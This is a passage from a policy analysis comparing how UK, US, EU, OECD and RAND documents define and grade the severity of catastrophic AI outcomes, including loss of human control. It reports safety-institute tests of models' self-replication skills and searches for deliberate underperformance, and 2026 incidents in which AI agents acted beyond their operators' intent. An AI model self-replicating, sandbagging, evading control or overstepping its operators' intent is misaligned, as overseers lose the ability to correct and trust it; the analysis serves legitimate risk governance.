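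That argument properly separates severity from likelihood. "Irreversible" is also a stricter test than the one in the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition includes cases where people could regain control at extreme cost. But the section does not describe what would follow the loss of control, so readers cannot check how severe it would be.

The tests measure whether AI systems are getting better at the skills they would need to escape control. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, although the Institute thought they would probably fail in real conditions. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found none. These results help to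 estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they do not measure how much harm it would cause.

The Institute also examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of new tools let AI carry out actions such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. This was a move towards the 2023 discussion paper's condition for catastrophe, that AI systems have some control over military or financial systems. However, moving a customer's cryptocurrency involves far less control than running a country's banks, and the Institute did not check how people used the tools. It reported the trend under "societal impacts", separately from loss of control.

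The Institute studied emotional harm more directly. In a UK survey of 2,028 people, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. When one companion service broke down, many users of an online forum described anxiety, depression or disturbed sleep. Like the International AI Safety Report, the Institute pays more attention to the distress of chatbot users than to the lives people would lead after losing control of AI.

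A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 combines several of these accounts. It takes its explanation of passive and active loss of control from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and much of its material on impact from the Government Office for Science. The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it appears, because the later ones partly repeat the earlier ones.

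The briefing makes one useful point about severity, that the impact of losing control of an AI system would depend on its "powers and objectives". Most official papers consider only powers, which determine how much a system could do. Objectives also matter because, depending on them, equally powerful systems could leave people comfortable, dead or miserable. The briefing doesn't develop the point beyond noting that some experts see an existential risk if AI controls weapons or finance.

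### Incidents and warnings in 2026

In the Government Office for Science's first scenario, AI agents of the late 2020s seize data and computing power to complete their tasks. By September 2026, ministers were dealing with milder real cases. Kanishka Narayan, then the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" in several incidents that summer, including some that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported. People had given each agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. Such incidents are evidence that AI can act against its operators' wishes, but they do not show how bad a lasting loss of control would be.

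On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported his concern that self-improving AI systems could leave humans out of the process. Self-improvement was one of five dangerous capabilities the Government Office for Science listed in 2023.

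The directors of the AI Security Institute had written to Burnham the day before, warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham's principle that humans must *always* retain control goes further than the 2023 papers. Under the discussion paper's condition, losing control of a system that could do little damage would not be catastrophic. The principle makes no exception for such systems, so it could rest on the view that human control is valuable in itself, but it could equally be a precaution against deaths and disruption. People who hold either view can support it, which helps in a negotiation but leaves the reason for the principle unclear.

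Earlier that month, three years after the government published its papers, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had pointed to a related gap. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, and the first is "Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee argued that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts.

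### Which of the five questions the papers answer

| Question | What the UK papers contain | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| How many people die? | Extinction; loss of life from misuse | Any death toll short of extinction |
| Can anyone undo it? | "Permanent" and "irreversible" loss of control; irreversible dependence | Whether a societal collapse has to be permanent |
| Who decides afterwards? | AI systems that steer society; one dominant company; threats to democracy | Whether losing power is a catastrophe in itself |
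| How do survivors fare? | Poverty, fraud and distress in the nearer term | Life after a loss of control or a collapse |
| Whose welfare counts? | That of people and their societies | Animals and AI systems |

The papers are clearest about reversibility, although they apply "irreversible" more often to the loss of control than to the harm that follows. They are clear about deaths only for the most extreme outcomes. Whether an outcome that killed half of humanity would count as existential depends on whether society also collapsed.

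The UK government papers contain more material than the International AI Safety Report on who would make decisions after a severe AI outcome. They describe a handover route by which people could lose the power to steer their society, and Schaake's summary treats the loss of democracy as existential. But the Government Office for Science's definition, the only explicit one in the three 2023 papers, excludes these outcomes unless they also lead to extinction or collapse.

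The papers describe survivors' lives in detail only in the less extreme cases. The five scenarios show how unemployment or fraud might feel to the public in 2030, but none of the papers covers whether people who had permanently lost control would be comfortable, poor or in misery. None treats lasting suffering, or the welfare of animals or AI systems, as a separate category. Leaving out animals and AI systems is unsurprising in papers about protecting the public, but it means that a future full of suffering digital minds would not count as a bad outcome if humans prospered.

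These descriptions are all in words. To compare AI with floods or pandemics, the government uses the numerical impact scale of its National Risk Register.

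## Official scales that put numbers on severity

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the UK. It scores floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and power failures from 1 to 5 for impact, its word for severity. AI has no separate score, but the Register shows how a government can grade very different disasters on one scale. California and New York take a simpler approach to AI, using a single threshold for catastrophe set in numbers of people and dollars. Instruments from the EU, the OECD and the US federal government describe severity in words, and some include kinds of harm that the numerical scales leave out.

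### How the National Risk Register scores impact

The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. The edition before it, the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), explains the scoring method, which has the same structure as in the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023):

1. The department responsible for a risk describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". This is the worst plausible version of the event, after ruling out highly unlikely variations.
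2. The department scores the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm.
3. Officials combine the seven scores into one impact score from 1 to 5.
4. They plot that score on a grid against the scenario's likelihood, which they score separately.

The seven dimensions are:

- human welfare, which includes deaths, casualties and people who need evacuation or shelter
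- behaviour, including public outrage
- essential services, such as healthcare, water, energy and banking
- economic damage
- environmental damage
- security, including effects on the police, the armed forces and the courts
- international effects, such as damage to the UK's foreign relations or violations of international law

The scale counts some psychological suffering, since casualties include people whose mental health suffers as well as those who are ill or injured. Departments also describe, separately from the score, how a scenario would affect vulnerable groups.

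The 2025 edition gives example thresholds for three kinds of harm. (The first two casualty ranges overlap in the original.)

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

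These thresholds seem to have stayed the same in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" cyberattack in the new edition as one with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

Any scale that scores both deaths and financial losses on the same levels implies a rough exchange rate between them. On this scale, 41 deaths match £100 million of damage at the bottom of level 3, or about £2.4 million per death. At the bottom of level 5, 1,001 deaths match £10 billion, or about £10 million per death. The government doesn't present these figures as the value of a life, and they don't account for casualties or the other dimensions.

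The method for combining the seven scores is less clear. The 2025 edition states only that officials combine them. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) adds that impact is "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions, but neither document gives a formula. The choice of formula could make a large difference. Suppose a scenario scores 5 for essential services and 1 on each of the other six dimensions:

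- average: (5 + 6 × 1) ÷ 7 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, or "limited"
- highest single score: 5, or "catastrophic"

The guide's wording suggests that the method is closer to the second calculation, and one real case fits this reading. In 2025 the failure of water infrastructure had an impact score of 1, the lowest possible. In 2026 it scored 5, because further analysis had found much more significant effects on essential services than officials had expected. The change also shows how uncertain these scores can be, even for a familiar hazard.

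### What happens above the top level

Level 5 has no upper limit. The 2025 edition's worst-case pandemic, in which half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, could cause up to 840,000 deaths. That is about 840 times the number needed to reach level 5, but the pandemic gets the same impact score as a failure of the national electricity network.

The death thresholds rise about fivefold from one level to the next, up to level 5, which has no upper limit. The pandemic therefore scores 5, and so would the death of everyone in the UK, about 69 million people. If the UK Government had continued the pattern, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, the pandemic would be at level 9, and the death of everyone in the UK would be at level 11.

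An open-ended top level is reasonable for emergency planning, because planners mainly need to know whether a disaster is too large for ordinary arrangements. Beyond some point, a larger disaster doesn't change who takes charge. The score also has practical consequences. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government reported that the Cabinet Office had written a central operational plan for each "catastrophic" risk. But the scale is much less useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing one catastrophe rather than another.

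Two other rules keep the worst outcomes off the scale. One excludes highly unlikely variations, which removes many extreme scenarios before anyone scores them. The other focuses scores on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. "Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" scored 4 in 2025, one level below a national power failure.

The scale doesn't include animals in its count of deaths. The 2025 edition's foot and mouth disease scenario, in which about 1.9 million animals are culled, scores 4. Its bird flu scenario, in which about 8 million birds die or are culled, scores only 3. Both scenarios' accounts of recovery cover trade, farming, the rural economy and the environment, but not the animals' suffering.

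### How the UK government classifies AI

The Register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a continuous problem that gradually erodes the economy, communities, national security or people's way of life. Chronic risks don't get an impact score.

Chronic risks have a separate publication, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, which came out on 8 July 2025 and covers 26 risks, including climate change, fraud and resistance to antibiotics. It uses evidence reviews, workshops about possible futures and maps of how risks affect one another instead of scores. According to the analysis, assessments based on probability and impact work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems.

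That is a sensible reason not to give climate change a single number, but the lack of a number for AI leaves readers with a list of harms and little indication of which would be worst. The AI chapter covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, images of child sexual abuse, job losses, inequality and energy use. Its longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI will displace and whether there will be an AI arms race. A diagram also includes the risk that people might use frontier AI to design biological weapons. The chapter doesn't mention loss of control or extinction. It cites the 2023 paper in which the Government Office for Science discussed existential risk, but only for what AI systems can do, such as pass exams.

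In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) said that the Register and the Chronic Risks Analysis already covered AI as a chronic risk. He added that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does include loss-of-control scenarios. He didn't say how severe the department thinks they would be.

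AI can still affect scores indirectly. For the 2026 edition, the UK Government required departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, could make acute events worse. For example, a department scoring a cyberattack on a water company could account for AI making such attacks faster and easier to launch. This approach suits AI that strengthens existing threats, but not loss of control, which could happen suddenly, like an acute risk, or over many years, like a chronic one. A sudden loss of control could in principle have its own entry and impact score, but a gradual one would have no score under the current system, however severe the result.

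The 2026 Register also has a new entry on interference in democratic processes, such as attacks on election systems and intimidation of voters. But none of the seven dimensions directly measures how much power people have over their government, so officials have to express damage to self-government through other effects, such as public outrage or disruption to government services.

### California and New York

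California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places duties on companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Many of those duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". Under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, a company's model must materially contribute to one of two results:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
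- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

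The cause therefore matters as much as the amount of harm. Suppose an AI system managing a power grid makes a mistake and 60 hospital patients die in the blackout. The death toll is above the threshold, but the blackout would probably not count because nobody used a weapon, the system didn't evade control, and a fatal mistake isn't murder. The law also excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government, from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

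SB 53 treats loss of control of a model only as a possible cause of harm. If a model escapes its developer and nobody dies, suffers a serious injury or loses property, no catastrophe has occurred under the law, even if nobody can ever recover the model. Below the catastrophic level, a "critical safety incident" includes any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The law therefore has two grades for loss of control, one starting at a single injury and the other at 51 deaths or serious injuries. It has no higher grade, so an outcome that killed a million people would be graded the same as one that killed 51.

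SB 53 counts a death and a serious injury equally and doesn't define "serious injury". Elsewhere it sets a shorter reporting deadline for an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury". Because the definition of catastrophic risk lacks the word "physical", a lawyer might argue that it includes severe psychological harm.

The number 50 was a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. By September 2025, another Assembly analysis gave the figure as more than 50, while the financial threshold was still $1 billion. Dividing the final figures gives $20 million of damage for each person killed or seriously injured, compared with $10 million in the earlier version. Nothing suggests that legislators intended this ratio, and they may have just wanted two round numbers. SB 53 requires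 a yearly review of its definitions of AI models and developers, but the review doesn't have to consider the thresholds for harm.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) explains that the amendment brought the Act closer to California's law. The final thresholds appear to be the same as California's, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, and the exclusions are similar.

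The two laws differ on what counts as evading control. In New York, evasion counts only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a condition that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes from the Act. Taken literally, this is circular, because the condition is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. It is probably meant to exclude trivial cases, such as a model that ignores an instruction to stop writing. The Act also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like California's deadline, it does not mention mental harm.

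### The EU's Code of Practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who chaired the Bletchley roundtable on AI in society. The Code sets no numerical threshold for severity like California's 50 people or $1 billion. Companies estimate the probability and severity of harm themselves, then decide what level of risk is acceptable and give their reasons.

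The Code's chapter on safety and security lists five types of risk: to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Companies covered by the chapter must always assess four specific risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

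They must also look for other risks within the five types. The Code's examples include concentration of power and harm to public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare and democratic processes.

The Code mentions both mental health and non-human welfare, so it is broader than the International AI Safety Report, which in practice measures severity by what happens to humans. The Code doesn't define non-human welfare, but the phrase clearly covers animals and could cover AI systems if they turned out to be capable of suffering. However, non-human welfare is one item in a list of examples, and a company could move on after considering it briefly and finding no serious risk.

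The Code treats irreversibility as one of several features that help make a risk systemic. The others include how fast the harm happens, whether it sets off further harm, and whether a few people or events could have a disproportionate effect. A risk counts as irreversible if the damage would be persistent or permanent, or would take extraordinary effort or expense to repair.

This resembles the 2026 International AI Safety Report's test for loss of control, except that the Code's test applies to the damage and can be used for any risk. A company could therefore describe a pandemic, a collapse of trust in elections and a loss of control in the same terms. It would still have to decide how much irreversibility adds to severity, because the Code gives irreversibility no weight or score.

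### The OECD's three grades

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions of AI incidents in 2024. The definitions form a three-grade scale for harm that has happened.

An AI incident involves injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI incident involves worse harm of the same kinds. A single death qualifies, as does a serious violation of human rights, but disruption of critical infrastructure qualifies only if it is serious and irreversible. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

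The lower two grades depend mainly on how badly an incident harms people, rights, property or the environment, while the top grade depends on whether society can cope. A cyberattack that closed every hospital on a small island might be a disaster there, but a large country that lost the same number of hospitals might manage by sending patients elsewhere. The definition is therefore useful to governments of both small and large countries, but it sets no fixed amount of harm that separates a serious incident from a disaster.

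The OECD notes that the effects of a disaster can be local and immediate or widespread and long-lasting. Like level 5 of the UK Register, the category has no upper limit, so it could include both a flooded town and the end of civilisation. An outcome in which people permanently lost power to AI systems that ran society smoothly would be hard to classify. The definition might cover it through human rights, which include taking part in government, but a society that worked well would not obviously have exceeded its ability to cope.

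### RAND's assessment of global catastrophes

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. It requires the federal government to assess global catastrophic and existential risks and to report within a year, then every ten years, according to PolicyRisk, a reference site. RAND, a research organisation, produced an assessment in 2024 that covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

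RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale", and mentions extinction as an even worse result. Both grades start far above the top of the other scales. A disaster that killed 2,000 people in Britain would be catastrophic in the National Risk Register but would fall far short of RAND's definition.

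The definition doesn't specify how many deaths would set back civilisation, or for how long. Like the Government Office for Science's definition of existential risk, it includes a collapse from which civilisation recovers. It is less clear whether it includes permanent rule by AI systems over comfortable people. Such rule would harm civilisation if self-government is part of what makes civilisation valuable, but someone who measured civilisation by its wealth and technology might see no setback.

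### Why officials count deaths and dollars

A numerical threshold lets people check one another's judgements. If a company denies that an incident in California was catastrophic, investigators can count the injured and estimate the damage. A claim that the incident was not "severe" would be much harder to test. Numbers also make changes easier to see, such as when Californian legislators halved the number of people in their definition, or when the UK's assessment of water failures rose by four levels in a year.

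Countable thresholds can also attract support from people with different values. People who disagree about how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors can still agree on a law to prevent incidents that kill 50 people.

However, the thresholds omit the matters on which these people disagree. They also miss harm that builds up slowly. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide in each of 60 towns over a year, the deaths would exceed California's threshold, but they would not come from a single incident. Job losses spread across an economy could reduce many people's incomes and health without any event that could be scored in the UK Register.

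A count of deaths and damage also leaves out some of a disaster's consequences. The Register partly allows for this by factoring in how long the harm would last, and its summaries describe recovery in words. The American thresholds do neither, so a $1 billion loss that insurers repay within months counts the same as one that permanently ruins a town.

The instruments with exact thresholds tend to cover fewer kinds of harm. Officials already have everyday units for deaths, injuries and money, but there is no agreed unit for losing the power to govern oneself. The table compares only definitions and thresholds, so "not specified" doesn't mean that the organisation considers the harm unimportant.

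| Harm or feature | UK Register | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code | OECD | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Five levels; the top starts above 1,000 | More than 50, counted with serious injuries | Under health and safety; no number | One is enough for a serious incident | Extinction; no other number |
| Injuries | Five levels; the top starts above 2,000 casualties | Serious injuries, counted with deaths | Under health and safety; no number | Serious harm to health | Not specified |
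| Money | Five levels; the top is tens of billions of pounds | More than $1 billion in property | Economic security; no number | Serious harm to property | Not specified |
| Rights | Violations of international law | Not specified | Fundamental rights | Human rights and some legal rights | Not specified |
| Reversibility | Duration of harm | Not specified | A feature of systemic risk | Irreversible disruption of infrastructure | Not specified |
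| Loss of self-government | No dimension of its own; democratic interference is a listed risk | Not a harm; evading control is a cause | Democratic processes, concentration of power and loss of control | Possibly through human rights | Not specified |
| Suffering | Mental health casualties | Possibly as serious injury | Public mental health and non-human welfare | Through harm to health | Not specified |

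## How the drafting process shapes what is said about severity

The Chair and the writers decide what the International AI Safety Report contains. Governments from about 30 countries nominate experts who comment on drafts, but the description of the worst outcomes does not have to be softened until every government accepts it.

### From the mandate to the final text

After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce the report. In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out principles and procedures for the work. They give the Chair the final decision on scope, choice of writers and content, "including wording in the final version". Reports should state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and stay neutral on policy.

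Bengio and colleagues describe the review process for the 2026 edition. Together with the 2024 rules, it comes to six steps:

1. The Chair takes advice from the Expert Advisory Panel, then decides the scope and appoints the writers and senior advisers.
2. A team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations, writes the first drafts.
3. Outside specialists review these early drafts.
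4. The team combines the drafts and sends the result to the Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
5. The writers and the Chair consider the comments and make changes where they think it appropriate.
6. The Chair settles the final wording and takes ultimate responsibility for it.

The Panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It "provided technical feedback only", so governments did not approve the text line by line. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even those of the Chair.

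The UK government's web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That is hard to reconcile with the drafting process, in which government nominees and companies read drafts and the writers acted on some of their comments. Several Panel members are also officials. The UK's nominee in 2025 was chief scientific adviser at the department responsible for AI, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) hosted the secretariat that organised the review. It would be more accurate to say that no company or government could insist on a change.

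Under the 2024 rules, the Chair and the secretariat try to resolve disputes by bringing the Panel to a consensus, and if they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version and can ask for their differing views to appear in a footnote or an appendix. These procedures applied to the first two publications, and the UK government intended to review them before any more. Its page on the Panel and procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* records only one later change, a new list of members in July 2025, so it is unclear whether members could still register dissent from the 2026 edition.

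### Why the 2026 edition covers less

The Chair's control over scope matters for severity because the report can't grade a harm that it doesn't cover. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to emerging risks and dropped bias, privacy and several other harms. Bengio explains the change in his foreword by saying that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement broader efforts such as the UN's scientific panel. The introduction adds that policymakers find it hardest to decide when to act where scientific understanding is most limited.

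Bengio writes that the change followed "extensive consultation", but the edition doesn't identify who asked for it. The documented reasons for the change are usefulness and a division of labour. Nothing in the published record suggests that a government wanted particular harms removed.

That division also affects which kinds of bad outcome the report covers. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword that the 2026 edition reviews the "concentration of power", but the edition has no section on it. It contains much more about AI systems escaping control than about a few people using AI to gain power over everyone else. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns in its executive summary that a concentration of AI capabilities in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture".

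### The one recorded dissent

*International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report of May 2024, ends with a section on differing views. Both entries come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who thought the report's general tone "excessively negative". He was concerned that the language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also wanted future editions to cover effects on education and democracy, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

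Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) reports that Seoighe saw himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so his comments may have reflected opinions besides his own. He didn't object to how the report classified or compared the worst outcomes.

His complaint about tone, the only recorded objection that the report was too negative, had no obvious effect on the passages about loss of control. The interim report mentioned extinction only in a quotation. The 2025 edition, which came after the complaint, was more explicit, adding that some experts took "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" seriously.

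Neither full edition lists a section of differing views in its table of contents. This could mean that the Panel was satisfied, that members saw little point in recording dissent, or that those who disagreed most left the process.

### The missing American nominee

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce was on the Panel for the interim report and the 2025 edition. A 4 July 2025 list of members for the *International AI Safety Report* names Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. The Panel list in the 2026 edition has no American nominee, though many researchers at American universities and organisations worked on the report as writers or senior advisers.

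Bengio confirmed that the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The government gave no public reason. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization around the same time, so it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general rather than objecting to anything in the report.

The report's most severe outcome, "marginalisation or extinction", appears in both the 2025 edition, which had an American on its Panel, and the 2026 edition, which didn't. This is only weak evidence that the United States had no influence on the wording, because American officials commented on drafts of both editions.

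### How disagreement becomes wording

The rules require the report to present disagreement objectively, and the 2026 section on loss of control does this mainly by attributing views to groups of people. Some experts "give credence" to outcomes as severe as marginalisation or extinction, while others consider such scenarios implausible. The section calls the scenarios "hypothesised", which is accurate because nobody has observed one.

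The section gives no probability for the worst outcome, and the phrase "some experts give credence" would fit very different states of opinion. Imagine two groups of 100 experts:

- In one group, 90 experts put the chance of extinction at 1% and the other 10 put it at zero. The average is 0.9%.
- In the other, 10 experts put it at 60% and the other 90 put it at zero. The average is 6%.

The phrase is true of both groups, but they differ in how many experts are worried and how worried they are. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible and four for the opposite view, but the number of publications doesn't show how many experts hold each position either.

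Attribution also lets the writers avoid grading the outcome themselves. They make judgements in their own voice when they have test results, for example that AI systems in early 2026 lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Their only judgement of its severity is that it is "potentially extreme". That phrase puts loss of control at the top of an unstated scale without indicating whether the harm is death, powerlessness or something else.

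The report handles disagreements about facts better than disagreements about values. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. Experts could agree on all of these, which affect what is likely to happen, and still disagree about how bad permanent AI rule would be. The 2026 section leaves out that disagreement, although a rule to explain where and why experts disagree would seem to cover it.

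### The wording of similar documents

Drafts of the International AI Safety Report and reviewers' comments don't appear to be public, so people outside the process can't check whether writers proposed finer severity categories and reviewers removed them. The next best evidence comes from documents about the same dangers written under different rules.

Governments negotiated the Bletchley Declaration themselves. China, the United States and the other countries present, along with the EU, agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration doesn't define "catastrophic", and it mentions neither extinction nor a permanent loss of human power. But "catastrophic" is stronger than "severe", which the 2026 International AI Safety Report uses in its executive summary. Governments were evidently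 willing to accept strong language, at least in 2023.

Researchers wrote the 2023 paper on managing extreme AI risks, later published in *Science*, without government nominees. At least seven of its 25 authors, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also worked on the 2025 edition of the report. The researchers were free to recommend policies in the paper and, for example, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Yet they described the worst outcome as "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", a phrase that later appeared in the report.

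The interim report came out in the same month as the *Science* version of the paper and didn't use the phrase. The phrase first appeared in the next edition, which cites the paper. The writers most likely borrowed it from there, but no document confirms this.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio and other researchers published under their own names, is blunter than the report he chairs, but on severity it doesn't distinguish more kinds of outcome than the report does.

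The UN panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. Like the International AI Safety Report, it aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Its executive summary warns that the gap between AI capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The examples that follow include fraud, disinformation, financial manipulation, the misuse of biotechnology and AI agents that violate instructions. The panel's use of "catastrophic" therefore covers at least as wide a range as "severe" does in the International AI Safety Report.

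The UN summary names some kinds of harm more directly. It refers to documented deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, to the erosion of democratic accountability, and to the erasure of cultures and languages. It doesn't mention human extinction. The UN panel is not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio is one of the UN panel's two chairs, and at least four other members have worked on the report as writers, senior advisers or members of the report's own Panel.

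The Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025 after a meeting in Singapore, builds on the International AI Safety Report. It is less useful here because it lists priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. People can agree that these areas need more research without agreeing about which outcome would be worst.

| Document | Who had to accept the wording | Free to recommend policy? | Worst outcome named |
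|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Each person who signed | Yes | Extinction |
| *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues | 25 researchers | Yes | Mass loss of life and the biosphere; marginalisation or extinction |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025 | Its authors | Yes | Extinction |
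| 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues | The Chair and writers | No | Marginalisation or extinction, as the view of some experts |
| United Nations executive summary | Panel members, in broad terms | No | "Catastrophic outcomes" |

None of these six documents distinguishes a comfortable loss of power from a miserable one, or mentions lasting suffering as a separate outcome. Four of them were free to recommend policy, and only one needed the agreement of governments, so the coarse grading can't be due only to rules specific to the International AI Safety Report. The process seems to have had more effect on how opinions are attributed. In *Science*, the researchers warned of extinction as their own view, whereas in the report, many of the same people attributed the concern to "some experts".

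### Did contributors compromise?

A vague phrase can help people with different fears agree. An expert who expects AI to kill everyone and another who expects humanity to survive but lose its power could both accept "as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" without accepting each other's forecasts or agreeing on which outcome is worse.

The phrase could have been a compromise, since the contributors to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". But no published document shows them bargaining over it, and its earlier appearance in the *Science* paper counts against the idea that they devised it for the report. A compromise is still possible, because the paper's 25 authors also described their paper as a consensus paper.

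Pressure from companies is easier to test. For the interim report, Bengio excluded reviewers from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026. After companies joined the review, extinction moved from a quotation into the main findings on loss of control, whereas the wording should have become milder if they had softened the treatment of severity. This doesn't prove that companies had no effect, because the writers also had more time and more research to draw on in 2025, but the grading was already coarse before companies took part.

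Drafting by consensus can also add categories of harm. Contributors who can't agree on which harm matters most may find it easier to include all of them. In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio promised more on the environment and on unequal access to AI, and the 2025 edition had a section on each. A contributor who wanted the report to cover lasting suffering or permanent dictatorship might have succeeded in the same way, but there is no public evidence that anyone asked for either.

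### Did the rules on sources exclude finer distinctions?

The interim report lists the criteria for a high-quality source:

- It makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages fully and accurately with existing research.
- It discusses objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods and examines the choice of methods critically.
- It makes clear the limitations of its methods.
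- It has been influential among scientists.

The 2025 edition repeats this list but calls the items "indicators", which suggests that a source didn't have to meet every one. The introduction to the 2026 edition leaves the list out.

These criteria favour studies with a clear method over essays about the distant future. The criterion of influence among scientists could be a particular obstacle for research on suffering outcomes, much of which comes from small organisations. But the rules don't require peer review, and they didn't exclude philosophy or speculation. The 2025 edition cites a philosophical argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity, Kasirzadeh's distinction between sudden and gradual catastrophe, and the production web story by Critch and Russell.

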